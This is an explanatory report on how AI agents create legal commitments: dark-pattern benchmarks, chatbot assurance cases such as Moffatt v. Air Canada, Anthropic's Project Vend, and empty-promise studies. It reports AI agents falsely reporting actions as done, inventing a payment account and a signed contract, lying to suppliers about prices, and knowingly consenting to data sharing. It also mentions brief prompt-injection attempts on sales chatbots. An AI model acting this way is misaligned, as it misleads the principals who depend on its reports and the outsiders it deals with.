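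FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, thinks the user has a better argument under the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce terms that are too one-sided and that the customer accepted through an unfair process. Companies usually answer that the customer had a chance to read the terms, which is less convincing if the customer never visited the page. But acceptance by software doesn't make the terms any more one-sided, and FBT Gibbons expects courts to remain reluctant to strike them down. The practice could also have told its agent to stop and show it the terms.

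It is also unclear whether a notice must be conspicuous to the person or to the agent. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested AI agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. Agents that read the page's code never clicked an advertising banner whose "Order Now" button was only part of the picture. With an off-screen text label that no person would see, they clicked the banner in 29 of 30 runs. Such agents may therefore detect a small grey line of text but miss a bold notice inside an image. A test of conspicuousness based on what a reasonable person would see would misjudge both cases.

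An older case suggests that courts may look at what the people running the software knew. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's program queried a database of domain names every day and collected the owners' contact details for marketing. Each reply included terms that forbade this use. Verio argued that it had not agreed, since the terms arrived only after the data. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because Verio kept sending queries and admitted that it knew the terms.

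Staff who know a site's terms from earlier visits therefore gain little by sending an AI agent instead. *Verio* does not settle what happens if nobody at the practice has ever seen the terms. Courts could fill this gap by extending to AI agents the agency-law rule that a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows.

### Instruction, settings or click

The practice told the agent what to do, someone set the agent up to accept standard terms, and the agent clicked to accept them. FBT Gibbons points out that any of these steps, or the payment authorisation, could count as assent. Which one counts matters most when the terms change between steps.

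Suppose the practice instructs its agent on Monday, the booking service adds an arbitration clause on Wednesday, and the agent signs up on Thursday. The clause applies if the agent's click was the assent, but if the instruction was the assent, it can hardly cover a clause that did not yet exist. The click is the better candidate because it responds to the terms on offer at that moment, and the law of attribution can treat it as the practice's own act.

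The instruction and the settings still help to show what the agent had authority to accept. An instruction to open an account with a named service probably covers that service's ordinary terms, but an instruction to replace a household product less clearly covers a recurring subscription hidden in the seller's terms, one of FBT Gibbons's examples. The shop, the marketplace, the payment company and the agent's platform may each have terms, which can conflict. FBT Gibbons advises businesses to decide in advance which event counts as assent and to keep a dated copy of the terms in force at that moment.

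Consent to data use can be harder to establish than a contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, and the company must be able to show that it obtained that consent. If an AI agent clicked "Accept all" only to dismiss a banner, the click is weak evidence of what the user wanted. A European court might uphold a booking contract the agent made and still reject the consent.

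### Continued use and changed terms

Many terms of service allow the provider to change them and treat continued use as acceptance. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, and a customer who did not know about them kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit held that he had not accepted the new terms, because a customer cannot accept an offer he does not know about and has no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

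A provider may find it easier to show that it gave notice when its customer uses an AI agent. Suppose the booking service emails its new terms to the practice, and the agent that sorts the practice's mail files the message before anyone sees it. Under UETA's rule on receipt, the practice has still received the message. The service might also display the change at log-in. An agent that logs in every night to fetch the next day's appointments could close that notice and use the service 30 times before a person visits the site. The practice could say, like Douglas, that nobody there knew, but the service sent the notice to a place where the practice had chosen to have software handle its messages.

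### How often AI agents accept things nobody asked for

Three research groups have measured how AI agents respond to dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some of these choices create commitments, and others waste time or lead to a worse product.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) where researchers can switch 14 dark patterns on or off. Six web agents, all using GPT-4o, ran 88 scenarios three times each, with one dark pattern per scenario. On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41.1% of the time, from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern.

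The agents with low rates mostly avoided the trap because they got stuck or gave up before it could work, not because they were more careful. The researchers saw this in most of the 50 recordings they reviewed in which the weaker agents avoided the trap but failed the task.

Of the 14 patterns, 11 are designed to obtain a payment, a subscription, an agreement or a permission. One pop-up offers a free trial that later charges the user's card. The "continue" button is easy to find, but the option to refuse is hidden behind "more options". Another pattern adds a warranty to the cart. The health portal presents a privacy notice in small grey print for the user to agree to. The other three patterns promote a sponsored product, an app download and a "donate now" advertisement. The 41.1% average covers all 14 patterns, so it is not the rate of unwanted commitments.

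*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Depending on the agent, the unwanted outcome that the pattern promotes occurred in 59.6% to 78.5% of runs on the generated sites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the copies of real sites. The paper's headline figure of over 70% fits the four agents that the researchers built with a simple common design, at least on the generated sites. The two standalone agents did somewhat better. Each task on a generated site also had a version without the dark pattern. On those versions, every agent completed at least 98% of tasks and none produced the unwanted outcome, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the failures.

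The researchers also recruited 200 people, who fell for 31.0% of the patterns on the generated sites but 54.5% of the "sneaking" patterns, which slip extra items or fees into an order. The best agent, OpenAI's o3 running in Browser-Use, fell for 50.0% of the sneaking patterns. Human shoppers therefore can't be relied on to catch the trick that most directly adds costs.

Some agents noticed a trick and consented anyway. A question on one site read, "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information with third parties?" The agent recognised the double negative as deceptive and reasoned that it did not want to allow sharing, but chose "YES", which allowed sharing. Another agent, whose prompt included definitions and examples of dark patterns, still pressed a button marked "TLDR: ACCEPT" after remarking that nobody reads terms and conditions.

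*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents WebDecept, a benchmark that combines 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception, and tests agents based on five models. In one scenario, the cart contains a donation that nobody requested. When the prompt warned only that websites might be untrustworthy, in every run that reached the cart, the agent went on to checkout with the donation still in it.

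When the prompt told the agents to check for unrequested items, the rate fell to between 11% and 27%, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate, but its completion rate on these tasks also fell, from 53% to 9%. The rules worked less well when the total was 20% too high. Even when told to check the sum, the agents proceeded in 75% to 100% of the runs that reached that point. GPT-5.1 never caught the 20% increase, though it often caught larger ones.

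The benchmarks count very different outcomes as failures:

| Outcome | Benchmark | Effect on the user's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial that later charges the card | TrickyArena | Duty to pay unless the user cancels |
| Warranty or donation left in the cart | TrickyArena, WebDecept | Larger debt to the seller |
| Inflated total paid | WebDecept | Larger debt to the seller |
| Cookies or data sharing accepted | TrickyArena, DECEPTICON | Permission that the site may rely on |
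| Promoted product chosen | TrickyArena, DECEPTICON | None beyond the purchase the user wanted |
| Pop-up clicked or false link followed | WebDecept | None until the agent agrees to something |

Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models fell for dark patterns more often. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, the rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. But the smallest completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so its rate may be lower because it reached fewer dark patterns, as the weaker agents did in TrickyArena.

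Newer models can do better. The BrowserUse agent fell for 69.3% of TrickyArena's single patterns with GPT-4o. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports a rate of 29.5% for BrowserUse with GPT-5.6-Luna and no added defence, but 54.4% when a scenario combined several patterns.

All of these rates describe what happens when an AI agent meets a trap, not how often it meets one. Traps are common, however. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and its foreign counterparts, cited by Ersoy and colleagues, found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined.

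### A subscription for a prize draw

An AI agent can also take on an unwanted commitment because the page requires it before the agent can complete the user's request. Nitu and colleagues gave agents ten tasks on their copy of the newspaper site and ran each task ten times per model. The models had refused to complete payment steps without card details, so the researchers put fictitious details in the prompts.

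In two tasks, the agents had to find sports news, and the most suitable article was behind a paywall. No agent bought a subscription in either task. They reported the headline or used free articles instead. In another task, the user asked the agent to find and sign up for any prize draws or contests. The site was offering 20% off digital subscriptions with a chance to win a trip for two. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. In its other three runs, Gemini did not recognise the offer as a prize draw.

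Nitu and colleagues see this as a failure to weigh costs against benefits. It is weaker evidence that the agents exceeded their authority, because the user had told them to enter any draw they found and had supplied a card number. A court might well hold the user to the purchase. A careful assistant would still have asked first, because the user never mentioned paying.

The instruction also left the price to the agent. In the three tasks where agents could choose a subscription, Claude took the cheapest plan in 24 of 30 purchases, while Gemini took the most expensive digital plan in 20 of 27. Two users who gave the same instruction could therefore owe quite different amounts depending on the model.

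The agents differed just as much in how they handled cookie banners. When a banner sat at the bottom of the page without blocking anything, GPT-4o ignored it in all ten runs, while Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies every time. None of the models opened the detailed settings. But they all declined a banner that used crude pressure, including a claim that 97.3% of users chose "full activation".

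### A record of what the agent accepted

If the booking service and the practice later disagree about which terms applied, they will need a record. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes one for AI agents that use other agents or online tools. Kadaboina had earlier built a system for a consumer technology company that stored every version of the terms each user accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had agreed to the terms but did not show whether they had understood or followed them.

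Anumati, named after a Sanskrit word for consent, uses three kinds of record:

- A policy document lists the service's rules in a form that software can read. It carries a version number and a hash, a code computed from the contents that changes if they change.
- A consent record contains the agent's response to every rule, including whether it understood the rule and whether it disputes it. The service must block functions that depend on a disputed rule.
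- An adherence event records which rule the agent checked before an action, what it decided and why.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data service's policy, which prohibited combining data for behavioural profiling. The system then blocked a request for that purpose but allowed a statistical analysis.

When the service publishes a new policy, the agent must review it and consent again before making further calls. The agent must also review the policy and consent again if its own model, tools or instructions change, since a new model may interpret the same rule differently. A new, dated consent would replace acceptance by continued use.

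The hash can prove which list of rules a consent record refers to. But it covers only the machine-readable list and a link to the full legal text, not the text itself. A provider could therefore add an arbitration clause to the legal text without changing the hash.

Proof that the agent followed the rules is weaker still. The agent reports that it understood them, and the system assumes the report is honest. The agent could log a sensible reason for requesting data and then misuse the data. Records can carry digital signatures, but Kadaboina's software does not yet check them. Even checked signatures would not stop the two sides from rewriting the history together, so the design lets them anchor records in an outside ledger.

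Kadaboina argues that even a false record is useful, because an agent that acknowledges a prohibition and then breaks it leaves clear evidence of bad faith. Such a record could also hurt the user. If the practice's agent had marked an arbitration clause as understood, the practice would struggle to argue that it had no notice. Anumati works only between programs that support it, so it would not record an AI agent ticking a box on an ordinary sign-up page.

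## Offers and assurances in messages to outsiders

An AI agent that writes emails or chats with customers can cost its principal money with one friendly sentence about a price or refund. The counterparty can argue that the sentence completed a contract or was a careless misstatement, or can invoke promissory estoppel, a doctrine that holds people to some promises even without a contract. A counterparty with no legal remedy can still complain publicly.

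| Route | What the counterparty must show | What it can hope to get |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A definite offer, a matching acceptance and, in common-law countries, something given in exchange | The value of the deal as agreed |
| Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss | The loss that came from relying on the statement |
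| Promissory estoppel | A clear promise, reliance on it, and unfairness if the promisor goes back on it | Anything from full performance to a mere defence, depending on the country |
| Social pressure | Nothing that a court would examine | Whatever the principal concedes to protect its reputation |

### Contracts made in passing

A party can enter a binding agreement by email without signing anything, as Bennett Jones' *When Does an Email Form a Legally-Binding Agreement?* (2015) pointed out after a dispute between the Vancouver Canucks hockey team and Canon. In *Achter Land & Cattle v South West Terminal*, a grain buyer texted a farmer a photograph of a flax contract, and the farmer replied with a thumbs-up emoji. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal accepted that the emoji could complete the contract, though Chambers' *GPG Corporate M&A 2025 Vol 1* (2025) notes that such rulings depend heavily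 on the facts. The Canadian law firm BLG (2025) says *Ross v. Garvey* set a similar precedent in British Columbia, except for contracts for land.

People wrote all these messages, but in *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, TC Walker Lawyers expects Canadian courts to apply the traditional elements of a contract when AI is involved too. A model trained to be agreeable will often write something like "Sounds great, let's do it!", and a supplier who has just named a price can plausibly read that as a yes.

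Project Deal, an Anthropic office market in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, produced some clear acceptances. One agent suggested around $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent proposed $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent wrote "$65 it is!" Only that last message accepted a stated price unchanged. In another run of the market, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

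Some businesses use software to negotiate prices with customers. Fortune (2024) described Nibble, a negotiating chatbot used by the British mattress company Eve Sleep. George McGowan, a London engineer, first told it to ignore its instructions and sell him a mattress for £500. It refused and made a counter-offer, and he eventually got the price down from £940 to £870. Eve Sleep had deployed the chatbot to make such deals, so the company would have struggled to argue that £870 was a mistake.

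A user wrote a prompt that made a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1 and call this "a legally binding offer", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*. That phrase does little to make the offer binding, because the user had engineered the reply and could hardly have believed that the dealer meant to sell at that price.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's assurance concerns misrepresentation rather than contract. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out the reduction once travel was complete.

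Moffatt bought separate flights there and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applies the elements of negligent misrepresentation to a chatbot's statement. Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The chatbot's statement was wrong, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available through a link. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part to trust. Rivers also accepted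 that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's, though news reports often quote it as Air Canada's claim about its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own actions, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

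Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, which an employee had put at about C$380 each way by phone. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to an arithmetic error.)

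In principle, damages for misrepresentation put the victim where they would have been without the false statement. On Rivers's findings, Moffatt would not have bought those tickets. The award instead gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, which is roughly what a contract claim would have produced. This helps explain why people remember the case as a company having to honour its chatbot's promise, although Rivers never found a promise or a contract to refund.

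Lawyers have been cautious about the ruling. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a post to a mailing list of law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee spoke for the airline.

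Air Canada also argued that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text. Low asked on the same mailing list, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, what the terms were and whether they would hold against a consumer. A company that shows a tribunal a clear disclaimer might therefore do better. The airline also gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal didn't consider whether a company could take reasonable care and still have a language model that sometimes misstates a policy.

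### Promises that someone relied on

Moffatt could complain of a misstatement because the chatbot had misdescribed an existing policy. A promise about the future is harder to challenge as a misstatement. If an AI agent writes "We'll order from you in April" and the company doesn't order, the statement was not necessarily false when the agent sent it.

Under promissory estoppel, American courts may enforce a promise if the promisor should have expected the other side to act on it, the other side did so, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. This is the usual formula, from the American Law Institute's restatement of contract law. The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires.

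Suppose a dental practice's AI agent writes to a flooring fitter, "The job is yours, please keep the first week of April free," before the practice and the fitter have agreed on a price. The fitter turns down another job worth $2,000, and then the practice hires someone else. Without a price there is probably no contract, but an American court could still award the fitter the $2,000. The practice would argue that no sensible fitter gives up paid work before agreeing on a price.

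A fitter in England would probably get nothing through promissory estoppel. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a woman sued her former husband for maintenance he had promised her, and the Court of Appeal held that the doctrine could not create a claim by itself. It mostly works as a defence for someone who already has a legal relationship with the promisor, and Canadian courts have generally applied the same rule.

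An assurance can still be an important defence. If a landlord's AI agent tells the practice that the landlord will accept half the rent until June, and the practice pays half and spends the rest on equipment, the landlord may be unable to claim the missing rent later, much as if it had released the practice from part of the debt.

### The BMW that a chatbot offered to buy

A 2026 dispute in Toronto shows how hard it can be to identify the contract in a short exchange of texts. Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto three years earlier. While the car was back at the dealership for an expensive repair, he asked online whether the dealership would buy it. He received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", a chatbot that never identified itself as AI, and he took Quinn for an employee.

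CBC News broke the story after Giacomelli shared the texts, and the other accounts draw on its report. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* follows the exchange most closely. In order, the messages and calls were:

| What happened | Likely legal effect | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn offers C$27,162.79 | An offer to buy | It might have been only an estimate |
| Giacomelli asks for C$28,500 | A counter-offer, which ends Quinn's offer | He might only have been asking whether the dealership would go higher |
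| Quinn calls the amount reasonable and says "the team" will consider it | No acceptance, since someone else still has to decide | The tone suggests a yes |
| Quinn writes "Let's lock in today at 3:30" | Either an acceptance or an appointment to settle the deal in person | The message names no price |
| An employee phones to withdraw the offer | The end of any offer still open | Too late if a contract already exists |
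| After CBC contacts the dealership, it offers C$27,162.79 again and Giacomelli accepts | A contract, once the paperwork is in order | Little |

AutoSpies also gives the counter-offer as C$28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives C$28,000. The higher figure has more support, but the legal analysis is the same for both.

The first message could not have created a contract, because Giacomelli did not accept the offer in it. He seems to have thought that he could ask for more and still accept that offer later. Common-law courts have rejected that idea since *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), in which a man offered £950 for a farm priced at £1,000, was refused, and then tried unsuccessfully to accept the £1,000 offer.

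Giacomelli could best argue that he was only testing the price. In *Stevenson, Jaques & Co v McLean* (1880), an English court held that a buyer who asked whether the seller would allow later delivery had made an inquiry and could still accept the original offer. But a specific higher price looks more like a counter-offer, whatever the sender meant. BLG draws a similar lesson from *Ross v. Garvey*, where the Garveys made a counter-offer although they only intended to negotiate some terms.

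The earliest message that could plausibly have formed a contract is therefore "Let's lock in today at 3:30". If a court read it as acceptance, the price would be C$28,500, the only offer still open, and Giacomelli would have been entitled to more than he received. If the message instead revived the old offer, he would still have had to accept that offer before the employee phoned, and he apparently did not.

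A lawyer CBC consulted thought the appointment made it reasonable to believe there was a deal, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. UCDA, an Ontario association of used-car dealers, takes the opposite view in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, citing the counter-offer, the quick withdrawal, and Ontario's requirement of a signed written contract. It also points out that the chatbot was not registered with OMVIC, the province's regulator of vehicle dealers, as a human salesperson must be.

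The association has an obvious interest in the outcome, and accepting its registration argument would reward a dealer for ignoring the licensing rules. Its point about the counter-offer is stronger. Quinn had just written that the team still had to consider the price, so a careful reader would expect another answer before the sale was final.

Scott Shadbolt, the sales manager, said that Quinn was only supposed to relay offers from human staff. After a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot had treated the balance of Giacomelli's car loan as the price the dealership would pay, which was really about C$20,000. The private limit on Quinn's role, like the dental practice's $500 limit on its printer order, would not have helped the dealership much if the texts had otherwise formed a contract. Whether the pricing error could have undone a contract is a separate question about the law of mistake.

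*Moffatt* offers little support for Giacomelli's case, although Jalopnik and The Autopian both cite it in his favor. Moffatt had spent more than C$1,600 on flights because of what the chatbot wrote. The dealership phoned Giacomelli moments after the last text, and there is no report that he had turned down another buyer or spent anything in the meantime. Without a loss from relying on Quinn, he would fail on misrepresentation and probably on promissory estoppel too.

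Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that the dealership reinstated its C$27,162.79 offer to the customer after CBC contacted it. The dealership probably had no legal obligation to pay that amount, which was about C$7,000 more than it had intended. The difference is nearly nine times what Moffatt won from the tribunal. The dealership also decided that only human employees would present buyback offers from then on, and that it would tell customers when they were dealing with AI.

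Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) concludes that software can schedule appointments with little oversight but should not make binding purchase offers without human approval. This division is sensible, but it would have missed the text message that set the appointment, which came closest of the messages here to making a contract.

### Discounts and near-contracts in an office shop

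Quinn's trouble came from one wrong number, but an AI agent can also commit its principal to a series of small bad deals by agreeing to what people ask. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports the first results, from June 2025.

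Employees persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes, and it then let other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, so customers who accepted got them below cost. When an employee pointed out that about 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

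Claudius also missed good deals. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. This did not accept the offer, so the shop had no right to the $100.

For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. This instruction resembles the misstatement in *Moffatt*, because a customer who followed it and lost money could argue that the shop had carelessly given false information that any reasonable buyer would have trusted. Claudius also falsely claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, but nobody was likely to lose money by believing that.

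In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* in December 2025, the team used newer models and made sure Claudius could see what it had paid for each item. The team also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

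A store credit is a commitment because the shop owes the customer goods later. Some of the earlier generosity therefore continued as store credit instead of lower prices. Anthropic got better results by making Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits.

Claudius and Cash also came close to making an illegal contract. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher, while the engineer would pay the shop if it was lower. Another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

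The parties may have gone beyond planning. Cash had called the idea "Brilliant!" and written that the shop would lock in the price now, but it had also listed getting exact supplier quotes as the next step. These messages are ambiguous in the same way as Quinn's. A court would probably not enforce an illegal contract against the shop, though the shop might still face penalties under the law that made the contract illegal.

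On another occasion, after an employee reported thefts, Claudius offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire and that the wage was well below California's minimum. If an outsider had accepted the job and worked a week, the shop's owner might have owed them the full minimum wage.

These reports are good evidence of what a language model will write under pressure, but weaker evidence of which offers and assurances strangers could enforce. Many of the customers were Anthropic employees looking for weaknesses. In the first phase, the wholesaler was secretly Andon Labs, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

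### Suppliers and job applicants

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of businesses that deal with outsiders. One is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that the founders signed the lease. The agent, Luna, then hired two full-time workers. According to Fortune (2026), they are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. They can therefore claim their wages from the company, even though they dealt with Luna when they applied.

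An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm for the same company. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet and advertised for staff. Fortune adds that Mona screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers on its own.

Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on both orders. An order can be binding even when it is useless to the buyer. Cafés regularly buy eggs, so the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake and could expect payment.

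An agent's bargaining can create liability too. Daily Sabah notes that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. A real supplier that cut its price because of such a lie might sue the company using the agent for misrepresentation. If a court treated the lie as the company's own deliberate misstatement, the claim would be fraud, which usually carries heavier consequences than a careless misstatement.

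Job offers are particularly risky because people give up other work to accept them. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan*, a 1981 Minnesota case, a pharmacist accepted a job by phone, resigned from his old one and turned down another offer. The new employer then hired someone else. An ordinary contract claim would have helped him little because the employer could have dismissed him at any time, but the state's supreme court allowed him to recover on promissory estoppel. An American applicant who resigns after an AI agent offers them a job by phone could make the same argument against the company that deployed the agent.

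## Promises the agent cannot or does not keep

The employer in *Grouse* could have kept its promise and chose not to. An AI agent can also promise something it cannot do, because a language model can write "I'll call you tomorrow" even if it will not be running then.

Suppose a dental laboratory is making a crown for one of the dental practice's patients. It asks the practice to confirm the shade by noon on Thursday and keeps a production slot free until then. The practice's AI agent replies, and the lab hears nothing more. Any of four failures could explain this:

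| Failure | What the agent writes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that nothing can carry out | "We'll confirm the shade by Thursday noon" | The agent runs only when a message arrives and cannot schedule anything |
| False report of completion | "I've just sent you the shade" | No tool call sent it |
| Promise without its enabling call | "We'll confirm the shade by Thursday noon" | The agent has a scheduling tool but doesn't use it |
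| Broken promise | "We'll confirm the shade by Thursday noon" | The agent schedules the task, but on Thursday it does something else |

An enabling call is the tool call that sets up what the agent promised, such as scheduling a promised confirmation. Anyone who can see the agent's tools and tool calls can spot a missing tool, a false report or a missing enabling call as soon as the agent replies. A broken promise usually becomes apparent only when the deadline passes.

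### Promises that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues use the term "empty commitment" for a promise that nothing in the system can carry out. Their rule covers promises to act after the agent's current turn, which runs from when it receives a message to when it hands back control. Such a promise is feasible if the agent could take some sequence of actions to do what it promised, once the promise's condition holds and within its time window. Otherwise the promise is empty from the moment the agent makes it.

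The actions open to an agent depend on its tools and on whether it can act after the turn, schedule later actions, remember earlier conversations and oblige other people to act. A promise can fail the rule in three ways:

- **Capability:** no tool performs the action, as when an agent without email writes "I'll email you the summary".
- **Temporal:** the action falls at a time when the agent won't be running, and it cannot schedule anything, as in "I'll remind you tomorrow".
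- **Agentive:** somebody else has to act, and the agent cannot pass the task on, as in "A colleague will call you back".

"Once you send the file, I'll review it" is not empty, because the agent runs again when the user writes.

Tang and colleagues put together 293 requests that invite promises about the future. Of these, 93 ask for reminders. The rest are split about evenly between monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering a fact for the next conversation. The researchers sent every request to agents in five set-ups:

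| Set-up | Tools | Replies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | None | 45.9% |
| Basic | Clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, scheduled tasks, reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, tickets and escalation to human staff | 23.7% |

These rates combine results from four open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B). The prompt described a generic helpful assistant but not when the agent would run. A reply failed if it contained an empty promise, a false report, or a promise the agent could have kept but made without the tool call needed to keep it.

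When the models had no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and 8.7% falsely reported an action as done. Qwen had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral the highest, at 59.7%. In another 41.2% of replies, the models openly declined or explained how users could get the result themselves, so they could often avoid the problem.

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests. Without tools, the models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something for next time but only 18.8% of monitoring requests. The researchers wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates, including almost all the memory requests, because they found no usable ones in public chat logs. On requests adapted from a collection of voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%. They estimate that chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contain only about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies, but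 few of those users had asked for anything to happen later.

The agent's role also affects how often its promises fail and why. When the prompt made the agent a support representative for a fictional utility company, the failure rate without tools fell to 30.6%. But 27.3% of its promises were empty because a colleague would have to act on them, compared with 1.3% for the generic assistant. These promises matter most to a company because customers take them as commitments from the company. When the agent had a ticketing tool, no promise failed for this reason.

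Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the one frontier model in the study, failed in only 4.4% of replies and openly declined or redirected the user in 81.6%. It made no false reports in its 5,860 replies across all set-ups.

### Promises without the enabling call

When the open-weight models had a scheduler, they did not make the necessary call for 16.4% of the feasible promises that needed one. In more than half of these cases, the agent was mainly asking for missing details, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. Excluding those replies, the rate was 7.6%. The equivalent rates were 8.6% with the memory tool and 2.3% with tickets.

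Tang and colleagues conclude that this failure remains in every model. With a scheduler, however, Gemma made no such promises, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.2%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The test was lenient. It checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

Llama failed in half of its replies when it had no tools, but when it had a scheduler, it backed 77.1% of its replies with a suitable call. None of the other three open-weight models reached 50% with a scheduler. A company that tests an agent without its tools could therefore reject the model that would do best with them.

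### Who labelled the replies

The failure rates come from an automated checker. GPT-6.1 Sol, which isn't told which set-up produced a reply, extracts the promises from it. Fixed rules then compare each promise with the agent's tools and tool calls, though a few unclear cases go back to the model. GPT-6.1 Sol also answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, including whether it reports an action that no tool call performed. Code then turns the answers into a label.

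Two people labelled 300 of the open-weight models' replies, including 100 that they both labelled. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker chose the same outcome as the human labeller 77% of the time, a kappa of 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures that people found, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures according to the human labels. Its most common error was labelling an open refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. After removing the estimated false alarms, and without adding back any missed failures, Tang and colleagues still put the no-tools failure rate at 31.5% or more.

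GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, and the human labels cover only the other four models. It also ran with some reasoning enabled and at a different sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The gap between 4.4% and 45.9% is probably too wide for these differences to explain, but the 4.4% figure is less reliable.

### Three fixes

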